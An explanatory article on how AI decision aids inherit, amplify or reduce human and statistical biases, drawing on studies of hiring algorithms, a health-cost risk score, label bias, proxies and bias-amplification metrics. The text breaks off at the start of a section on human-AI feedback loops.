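# Cognitive biases in AI-assisted decision-making: how AI systems inherit, amplify or reduce human biases, and how attempts to correct them are evaluated

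## What bias means when a person decides with an AI system

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system supplies a prediction, score or recommendation, and a person makes the final choice. Employers use such systems to pick applicants for interview, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Several disciplines study bias in these decisions but use the word differently. Psychologists mostly mean an error in thinking. Statisticians mean an error that does not average out, while lawyers and the general public tend to mean unfair treatment of a group.

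### One application, from old records to new ones

A recruiter may open a job application and see the word "recommend" beside the applicant's name. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one process that produces this recommendation. The study uses records from pymetrics, a company that built hiring algorithms for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 through December 2022.

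People play 12 or 16 short online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and the company records how they play. It also needs a *label*, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. The employer wants to know who will do the job well, but no record of that exists, so pymetrics used a stand-in. It treated the game records of at least 50 people currently in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. Training produces a *model*, a formula that separates the two sets as well as it can. The model therefore separates people who play like the current staff from people in general, which is not the same as separating good workers from bad ones.

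For each new applicant, the model turns the games into a *score* between 0 and 1. Scores above a *threshold* of 0.5 lead to a *recommendation* of "recommend", and scores below it lead to "do not recommend". Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get opposite recommendations, although the model rates them almost the same. Some employers preferred finer bands, sometimes in red, yellow and green, so two recruiters could see different things for the same score. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

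Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many for people to read. The recommendation matters less when there are fewer applications, and earlier research they cite found that applicants ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) classes such decisions as partly automatic, and quotes a warning that the human may "rubber stamp" the result for lack of "time, context or skills". One reason for this is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it.

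The *outcome* is known months later, when the new employee does well or badly. The employer learns nothing about how the people it turned away would have done. Hired or not, each applicant leaves a *new record*. pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and used them again if the person applied for another of its positions within 330 days. Anyone hired also joins the current employees, and the employer can choose the positive examples for a later model from that group.

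### Cognitive bias, statistical bias, disparity and discrimination

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated norm. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the classic 1974 article by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, argued that people judge uncertain things using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work but sometimes lead to severe, predictable errors. One of their experiments shows why the norm has to be explicit. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer. Half were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining background frequencies with new evidence, the odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in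 the first condition, but participants gave nearly the same answers in both. Their answers count as errors only when compared with a norm such as Bayes' rule.

Five cognitive biases matter most for assisted decisions:

- Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median answer was 25 for people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 for people who had seen 65.
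- Availability is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, as when a recruiter remembers one disastrous hire.
- Framing is choosing differently when the same facts come in different words: "90% survive" against "10% die".
- Confirmation bias is seeking out, or giving extra weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes.
- Omission bias is treating harm that comes from acting as worse than equal harm that comes from doing nothing.

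Effort and expertise protect only weakly against bias. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect, and Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced researchers made the same kinds of mistakes when they relied on intuition.

A *statistical bias* is a systematic difference between what a procedure estimates and the true value. It can arise even when nobody reasons badly. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) trace it to samples that do not represent the population and point out that it can occur without prejudice.

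A *disparity* is a difference between groups in decisions, errors or outcomes, whatever its cause and whether or not it is unfair. The pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a disparity of 5.8 percentage points. To tell whether the models misjudged anyone, we would also need to know how well the applicants would have done the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether game play predicts job performance.

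*Discrimination* is a narrower idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines it generically as putting someone at a disadvantage because of a trait the person has. It is direct when the decision-maker has the trait in mind, as when a manager fires a woman out of dislike for women. Indirect discrimination works through a neutral rule. For example, an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches will fire more women than men without thinking about sex.

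Philosophers disagree about whether the second case counts as discrimination, because they disagree about what "because of" means. If the phrase refers to causal explanation, the height rule discriminates against women, since being a woman makes a person more likely to fall below the minimum height. If it refers to the decision-maker's motives, the rule does not. The choice matters for learned models. A model that has no record of race, used by a recruiter who never thinks about race, cannot discriminate by race on the motive reading, however lopsided its recommendations are, but it can on the causal reading. One objection to the causal reading is that it is too broad, since it would also count a government's failure to increase school funding as discrimination.

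American law has a similar pair of concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the second is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw them has since gone to the White House for review. The statute itself has not changed. The National Law Review notes that the opinion is a position of the executive branch and that an agency cannot repeal the law.

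In practice the four often turn up together, but each can occur without the other three.

If the true percentage in the wheel-of-fortune experiment were 35, and equal numbers of people saw 10 and 65, the typical answers of 25 and 45 would average exactly 35. The pooled estimate would have no statistical bias, even though an irrelevant number moved every participant's answer. The participants would still show cognitive bias, but no group of people would gain or lose by it.

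A model can be statistically biased even if no one misjudged any evidence and no group fares worse than another. For example, a hospital might train a model on winter admissions to predict length of stay, because those are its only complete records. If patients stay longer in winter, the model might predict a day too many for every summer patient, whatever their sex, age or race.

Suppose an employer has ten men and ten women who are equally suited to a job, flips a fair coin for each, and hires seven men and three women. The result is a disparity, but the employer made no estimate or judgment that could have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats hiring by coin flip as arbitrary but not as discrimination.

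Discrimination can occur without faulty reasoning or unequal group totals. The encyclopedia describes a restaurant owner who refuses to hire a person of a certain race because racist customers would stay away. Suppose the owner correctly estimates the lost business, and a second restaurant across town hires enough people of that race to make the overall hiring rates equal. The owner has still turned someone away because of race, but a check that compares group totals would not detect it. Schwartz and colleagues warn of a less contrived case, in which a person with a disability may do badly on an assessment because of the disability and lose the job, even where a test finds that disabled and other applicants perform equally well as groups.

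### Bias and noise

*Noise* is random scatter between judgments that should agree. Olivier Sibony, who wrote a book on the subject with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, gave McKinsey Quarterly the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently. At least one of them is wrong, but neither necessarily tends to err in a particular direction. In the same interview, Kahneman defined bias statistically, as the average error in judgments. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, however, he used the word in a psychological sense, for a process that one can detect in a single judgment. Noise only shows up in a set of judgments, for instance when a fingerprint analyst examines the same print twice and reaches different conclusions.

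The difference between bias and noise matters because a recommendation can reduce noise while adding bias. Suppose five recruiters rate the same application, and the right rating is 60. Working alone, they answer 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The average is 60, so the ratings have noise but no bias. Then they see a model's suggestion of 70 and answer 69, 70, 70, 70 and 71. A common measure of total error, the mean squared error, equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). It is 0 + 50 = 50 before the suggestion and 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 afterwards. An employer who measured only consistency would see an improvement, even though total error by this measure has roughly doubled.

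### Compared with what?

Much of the argument about AI and bias is over whether systems inherit, amplify or reduce human bias. A system *inherits* a bias if its own bias is about equal to that of a chosen baseline, *amplifies* it if its own is larger, and *reduces* it if its own is smaller. There are at least four possible baselines: the training data, the unaided person, the model alone, and whatever procedure the organisation used before.

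Here is an invented example, with 100 men and 100 women in each row, all equally qualified.

| Who or what selects | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions in the training data | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Previous procedure, a panel of two | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| Model alone | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Recruiter with the model | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Recruiter alone | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The assisted recruiter's gap of 17 is a reduction from the gap of 20 when the recruiter works alone, but an amplification of the gap of 10 in the training data. Both comparisons are correct, so a vendor could advertise the first and a critic could publish the second. The previous procedure is probably the most relevant baseline for an employer deciding whether to adopt the system, because the system would replace it. In this example the previous procedure is the panel, and the employer would do better to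 keep it. An engineer looking for a fault in the training would compare the model alone with its training data.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a finding by Glickman and Sharot that interaction between humans and AI can worsen biases more than interaction between humans does. This comparison doesn't by itself show whether a person does worse with an AI system than alone. Some researchers avoid the word "amplification" for the joint effect of human and AI biases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "compound human-AI bias" instead, because the two sets of biases may also interact in other ways. For example, they could partly cancel if a recruiter underrates the same applicants that a model overrates.

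The choice of measure can also change whether bias appears to have grown or shrunk. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the selection rate from 50% to 20% for men and from 40% to 15% for women. The gap halves, from 10 percentage points to 5, but the women's rate falls from 0.8 to 0.75 times the men's. Researchers have defined many such measures, called fairness metrics, which do not always give the same result.

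### Five kinds of evidence that a correction works

The vendor might change the model and announce that the gap has closed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, separates the technical behaviour of a hiring tool from the outcomes of the whole hiring process. The evidence can be divided further into five kinds, ranked from weakest to strongest by how well they show whether people end up treated more equitably.

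1. A metric on held-out data, meaning records that the vendor kept out of the training. This describes the model and nobody's use of it. If the label is a poor stand-in for good work, the held-out records have the same defect.
2. Simulated decisions, in which researchers assume how people will behave and compute what follows. The assumption does a lot of the work. When Bommasani and colleagues computed what would happen if every applicant applied to every position, at least one model recommended each of them. With more realistic patterns of application, some applicants still met rejection everywhere.
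3. Laboratory decisions by people. Volunteers judge invented or historical cases with and without the correction, so their reactions are real. Their workload, their incentives and the consequences usually are not.
4. Real decisions, such as who got an interview after the change. These include everything that a laboratory leaves out, like a recruiter who ignores the new flag or a manager who overrules it.
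5. What then happened to the people decided about: whether they kept the job, recovered from the illness, repaid the loan. Equal interview rates do an applicant little good if the later stages of hiring undo them.

This order ranks evidence by how close it comes to people's lives, not by the quality of its design. A randomized laboratory experiment can be much better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison at one company, where the applicants, recruiters and job market may all have changed in the same year as the model.

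## How a model learns human bias from its training data

The usual argument that AI systems inherit human bias is that a model trained on records that contain biased decisions will itself be biased. The full argument requires four premises.

1. The people who made the past decisions treated some group worse than a stated norm allows.
2. The label consists of those decisions or depends on them.
3. The inputs contain enough information to tell members of the group from other people.
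4. Nobody removes the pattern before the recommendations go out.

Past decisions are often biased, but a disparity in the records doesn't prove bias, as the example of the employer who hired by coin flip shows. If some recruiters are too harsh and others too lenient with similar applicants, training mostly averages out their errors, because the model predicts the typical decision for people with given inputs. But if recruiters tend to err in the same direction, the model learns that error.

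The argument is strongest when the label is itself a human judgment, such as a hiring decision or a supervisor's rating. A model that perfectly predicts whom a biased recruiter will choose has to reproduce the recruiter's bias. The argument can fail when the label is an outcome that people did not influence. Suppose loan officers turned away many reliable women. A model trained on their approvals would learn to reject women, while a model trained on repayment would learn how well women repay, at least among those who got loans. But many outcomes depend on people more than they seem to, since an arrest requires a police officer and a diagnosis usually requires a visit to a doctor.

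A model also needs some way to tell the groups apart. Suppose recruiters mark every woman down by 2 points, half the applicants are women, and nothing in the inputs correlates with sex. The model will score everyone 1 point too low, and the ranking will not change.

Attempts to remove a learned bias can fail. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities even though pymetrics had tried to debias each of its hiring models.

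Even where this argument fails, a model can become biased for other reasons. The main ones are labels that don't match the goal well, labels assigned by biased people, groups that are rare or badly measured in the data, and proxies, which are variables that carry information about group membership even when it isn't recorded.

### A label that fits the goal badly

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The industry estimated at the time that such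 tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the hospital used the prediction as a score for health needs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient was between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the system prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

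Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost equal costs ($5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score), but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

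Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Every patient in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the difference. The likely causes are transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. If one of two equally sick people receives less care, that person costs less, so an accurate forecast of costs gives them a lower score. They would have to be sicker to reach the same score as the other person. Better forecasting would not have helped, because the lower costs were real.

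In the study, 17.7% of patients who qualified automatically were Black, and the abstract reports that remedying the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. The researchers got the second figure from a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could have known in advance.

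The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. Their results better show the effect of changing the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label used in training | Share who were Black | Share of all costs they accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
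| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

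Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. However, it is only a calculation on patient records, the weakest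 of the five kinds of evidence that a correction works, and it changed no one's care.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) argues that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever told patients they have diabetes could lead to too little screening in all groups, especially among racial and ethnic minorities, because this label depends on how often patients see a doctor. If doctors at the hospital also missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap in chronic conditions at equal scores was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8.

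Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one product. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias in care-management models trained on a nationally representative US survey. Obermeyer and co-workers later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. In the cases they had worked on, which were not a random sample, algorithms that predict the wrong target were "far more common" than algorithms that predict the right one but do so inaccurately for underserved groups.

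Researchers have since looked for ways to catch biased labels early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares possible labels on a small sample. It needed 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the original case using a public synthetic version of the hospital's data. They converted the cost score into a prediction of illness and found no detectable error on average. Within groups of similar patients, however, the score understated illness for the sickest third of the records and overstated it for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, so part of the original disparity arises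 because the score understates illness in very sick people of either race. A gap between Black and white patients also remained within that third.

### Labels from biased judges

In hiring and admissions, the label a model is trained to predict is often someone's opinion of the applicant, not a recorded fact like the cost of a patient's care. It is hard to measure how much of the evaluators' bias the model learns, because no one knows what their opinions would have been without it.

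In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) deliberately added bias to the training data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores by an average of *b* points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores. The models' inputs had no field for gender. They consisted of *embeddings* of the essays, letters, transcripts and résumés, which are long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.

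To measure the bias of the result, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The difference between the two predicted scores follows a simple formula:

bias of the model = baseline bias + 2*b* × *d*

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the unaltered scores, and *d* is how much the cues change the probability, estimated from the embedding, that the applicant is a man. In this data, *d* was 0.912 and the baseline was −0.67, or 0.67 points in favour of women. With *b* = 1, the altered labels favour men by 2 points, and the model's bias is −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in favour of men. The model therefore reproduces 91% of the added bias, and would reproduce none of it if *d* were zero.

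When *b* was 2.5 and the top 20% were admitted, almost no women got in. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men took the places of stronger women.

The baseline of −0.67 is odd because it shows a tilt towards women even though nobody had altered the labels. Models with a broader set of inputs, including more detail on past academic performance, showed almost no tilt, which suggests that the admissions officers had not favoured women. Isley and colleagues think that the embeddings left out information that affected the score and correlated with gender, so the models used gender as a substitute. They suggest that this might also explain why a well-known Amazon hiring algorithm penalised résumés containing the word "women's", which most people blame on biased hiring records. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not have Amazon's data to test it.

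### Quick choices and deliberate ones

The same person can produce more or less biased labels depending on how quickly they choose. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from the psychological finding that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. If so, a system trained on people's quick choices should favour those people's own group more than one trained on their deliberate choices.

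Their model separates how much a user would value an item, *u*, from whether the user clicks on it. For items from the user's own group, the probability of a click is the logistic function of *u*, which turns any number into a probability. For items from another group, it is the logistic function of *u*(1 − *b*), where *b* is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose *u* = 1 for every item. The user then clicks on own-group items 73% of the time, and on items from the other group 71% of the time when choosing slowly (*b* = 0.1) and 65% when choosing quickly (*b* = 0.4). The user values all the items equally, but a system trained only on clicks would estimate that the user prefers items from their own group.

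To test this, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people online to choose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signaled race and gender. The researchers gave some participants 5 minutes, told them this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points among those with 15 minutes and 3.1 points among those with 5.

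The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out users. The first placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than others, and the second placed them about 1 position higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. The algorithms again differed in the expected direction (3.3 positions against 1.9). But the theory also predicts more bias in the participants' own choices when they are hurried, and the experiment did not show this. Their preference for their own group was 0.5 points when hurried and 0.8 when not, and neither figure was statistically significant.

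Outside the laboratory, the team compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users in a separate survey reported choosing these with more thought. In the United States, 662 people shared their screens over Zoom and rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their feed, while interviewers recorded the poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those from the user's own racial group 1.19 positions higher. For People You May Know, with 436 participants, the team detected no difference and could rule out one larger than 0.19 positions.

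They repeated the audit with 200 people in India, using religion instead of race. News Feed favoured posts from the user's own religious group, Hindu or Muslim, by 1.11 positions. People You May Know again showed no detectable bias, although the smaller sample could not rule out a difference of up to about 0.8 positions.

The Facebook results fit the theory, but they can't show that its proposed mechanism caused them. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought goes into the choices, and outsiders don't know exactly how either works. Participants also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but suggested friends by how familiar they were with them. The film experiment is better evidence about the cause because it randomly assigned who had to hurry. Agan (2025) has registered online experiments on the same idea in *Automating Automaticity*.

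None of the participants were choosing job applicants or treating patients. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends the reasoning to professional work, using the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist's job. The algorithm predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, while its designers hope for the judgments radiologists would reach on reflection. By the same logic, a hospital or employer should want to know how long people spent on each decision before using those decisions as labels.

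### Groups that are rare or badly measured

People often blame model bias on training data with too few members of some group. Such data can cause errors when the same input means different things in different groups. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain test result have a disease in group A, but only 20% do in group B, and that the training data contain 900 patients with that result from A and 100 from B. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will learn the pooled rate, (720 + 20) / 1,000 = 74%, which is 6 points too low for A and 54 points too high for B. With equal numbers from each group, the pooled rate would be 50%, wrong by 30 points for both. Adding data from B spreads the error more evenly, but the model can't eliminate it without some way to distinguish the groups.

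A shortage of data from one group does much less harm if inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in both groups. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and chest X-rays. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept them in the test data, and measured the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies. In most datasets, the gap hardly changed even when they removed the whole group.

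Wrong labels increased bias far more than leaving people out of the training data. The researchers took people in the disadvantaged group with a positive label, such as women with high incomes, and changed some or all of these labels to negative. In the income data, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.21, and so did mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women. Mislabelling all of them raised it to 0.55. In the chest X-ray data, removing every woman raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while mislabelling all the women with positive labels raised it to 0.48.

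Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training altogether. With a fifth of the labels wrong, doing so narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The evidence that labels matter more than numbers is much stronger, at least for these datasets and the fairly simple models the team used for most of them.

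A group can be well represented in the training data and still be measured inaccurately. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a lender who uses days worked in the past three years to measure job stability. The employment of a woman who took maternity leave looks less stable than it is, even if every label in the training data is correct. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and vary in accuracy between racial groups. If the device reads too high for some patients, a model that relies on its readings will underestimate how ill they are. Health records may also contain wrong or missing entries for race, which makes such errors harder to find.

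### Proxies

Leaving race or gender out of a model's inputs rarely stops the model from using it, because other inputs act as proxies. The cost algorithm did not take race as an input, and Isley and colleagues gave their models no field for gender.

Isley and colleagues measured how strongly the proxies in their applications indicated gender. They trained a model to predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings, then tested it on pairs of one man and one woman. It correctly identified which was which 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they removed names, pronouns, titles and other explicit cues from the documents, accuracy fell only to 81.2%. The remaining signal comes from many small differences in writing and experience rather than from any single word.

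Strong proxies make biased labels more harmful. In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, the datasets in which other inputs revealed group membership almost perfectly had the largest gaps after the team corrupted the labels. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, even the maximum amount of label bias produced no statistically significant change. As the team removed, one by one, the inputs most closely related to group membership, label bias had less and less effect on the gap.

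When a model is trained on a proxy for the outcome of interest, giving it more information can make it less accurate, contrary to common belief. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains this with models that estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, using data that contain only arrests.

Suppose the police catch one offence in two in neighbourhood A, which they patrol heavily, and one in four in neighbourhood B. Two defendants, one from each neighbourhood, both have two past arrests. The defendant from A has probably committed about four offences, and the one from B about eight. Extreme behaviour tends to drift back towards the average, so suppose each defendant's number of offences moves halfway towards an average of four in the next period. The defendant from A will then commit four offences, leading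 to two arrests on average, while the one from B will commit six, leading to 1.5. A model that predicts arrests and uses the neighbourhood as an input will rate the defendant from A as the greater risk, although the one from B will commit more crimes. Without that input, the model would rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, a model should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, that input goes up with the recorded label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. No one can directly check how the input relates to the true outcome, which is missing from the data. Whoever builds the model therefore has to make an assumption about how policing, or access to care, shaped the records.

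This complicates the advice in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells developers to focus on the target rather than the inputs, on the grounds that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. Changing the target is probably the better remedy where a good alternative exists, as it did when the target was health costs. There may be no good alternative for offending or an applicant's merit, and then the choice of inputs matters a great deal. When Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and years of work experience, the models trained on the same biased scores showed almost no difference between the male and female versions of an application. Biased labels could still lead such a model to undervalue something that women do more often, such as public service, and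 swapping names and pronouns would not reveal it.

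## How a bias can grow inside a model and in the loop between model and user

The models in the previous section mostly reproduced the bias in their training data. Other models have a larger bias than their training data, which researchers call *bias amplification*. A bias can also grow when people learn from a model's output, or when developers train new models on the output of old ones.

### Measuring amplification

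Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure that later work builds on. They studied models that label what people are doing in photographs, and calculated a bias score for each activity:

bias towards women = images with a woman ÷ (images with a woman + images with a man)

The score for cooking was 67% in the training data and 84% in the trained model's labels for new images. The model therefore amplified the bias by 17 percentage points instead of only inheriting it, which would have kept the score at 67%. The average amplification was 5.0 points across activities, and 3.6 points for a second model that labelled objects.

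Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this measure can record an increase in bias as a decrease when one group is much larger than the other. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens but made up about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were associated with women. The measure treated ovens as associated with men because men appeared in more than half of the oven images. The model exaggerated the association with women, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

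The measure also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Men made up 70% of the people in images with keyboards, but 83% in the model's output. The model might have wrongly detected keyboards next to men or mistaken women at keyboards for men. Wang and Russakovsky showed that the error was in the gender labels, since the model detected too few keyboards in images of men.

Their own measure keeps the two directions apart. To find out whether a person's group affects the predicted task, it takes this difference for each group:

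Δ = P(model predicts the task | group) − P(task is present | group)

The measure reverses the sign of Δ if the group and the task occur together less often than expected by chance, then averages over all groups and tasks. Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a set of images are painting, and a model labels 36 of the women and 4 of the men as painting. For women, Δ is 90% − 75% = 15 points. For men, it is 10% − 25% = −15 points, which is reversed to +15, so the average amplification is 15 points. Swapping group and task gives the other direction, in which the task affects the predicted group. That direction rarely matters for assisted decisions, since hiring, for example, does not require predicting anyone's gender.

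Zero amplification means only that the model is as biased as its data. Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold. Yet among people who did not reoffend, the share rated high risk differed greatly between two racial groups.

### Why rewarding accuracy can amplify a bias

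Suppose 100 faces are indistinguishable to a model, and people have labelled 53 of them "sad" and 47 "happy". A model that labels faces at random in the same proportions agrees with the human labels 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time. A model that labels every face "sad" agrees 53% of the time. Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours the second model, which increases the bias towards "sad" from 3 points above an even split to 50 points above it, while improving agreement by less than 3 points.

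A model can amplify a bias even when its estimates are correct. Each face has a 53% chance of carrying the label "sad", but a 50% threshold turns every one of those estimates into the answer "sad". A cut-off had a similar effect in Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment, where almost no women got in once the added bias was large.

Changing the threshold can remove much of the amplification. Zhao and colleagues' object-labelling model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold so that the two figures matched, and amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

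Amplification also shrinks when the inputs tell the model more about each case. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for this. It assumes that the inputs follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes, and that the model is as accurate as the data allow. If *p* is the true share of "sad" faces, then

share labelled "sad" = 1 − (1 − *p*)Φ(β + *D*/2) − *p*Φ(β − *D*/2), with β = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D*

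Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *D* is the distance between the average sad face and the average happy face, in standard deviations. With *p* = 0.53, the model labels about 89% of faces "sad" when *D* is 0.1, 55% when it is 1, and 53.5% when it is 2. The 53:47 split has little effect when the faces are easy to tell apart, but when they are hard to tell apart, a single face rarely gives enough evidence to outweigh "sad" being the more common label.

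Removing this kind of amplification always makes the model less accurate. Leino and colleagues also found a kind that doesn't improve accuracy. A model with too little training data tends to rely too much on inputs that are only weakly related to the answer. When most of those inputs point towards the same class, the model predicts that class too often, even if the two classes are equally common in the data. Removing the overused inputs reduced this bias without harming accuracy.

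Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested when a model amplifies a link between group and class. They created artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images, and controlled how strongly inversion was correlated with each class. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Early in training, models relied heavily on the group if it was easier to recognise, but reduced the bias if the class was easier. Very small models amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones, probably because they couldn't learn the harder cues. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, give a theoretical account of a related problem, in which a model trained in the standard way mostly learns the traits of the majority and needs further training to learn those of the minority.

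These results suggest that models used in hiring and admissions may amplify bias, because an applicant's future performance is hard to predict from a file, while gender is easy to recognise, as Isley and colleagues found. Hall and colleagues used only artificial groups, though, so they showed that the mechanism exists but did not measure how large it is in a real hiring tool.

### When people learn from the model

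In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked a small bias as it passed from people to a model and then to other people, in experiments with a total of 1,401 participants.

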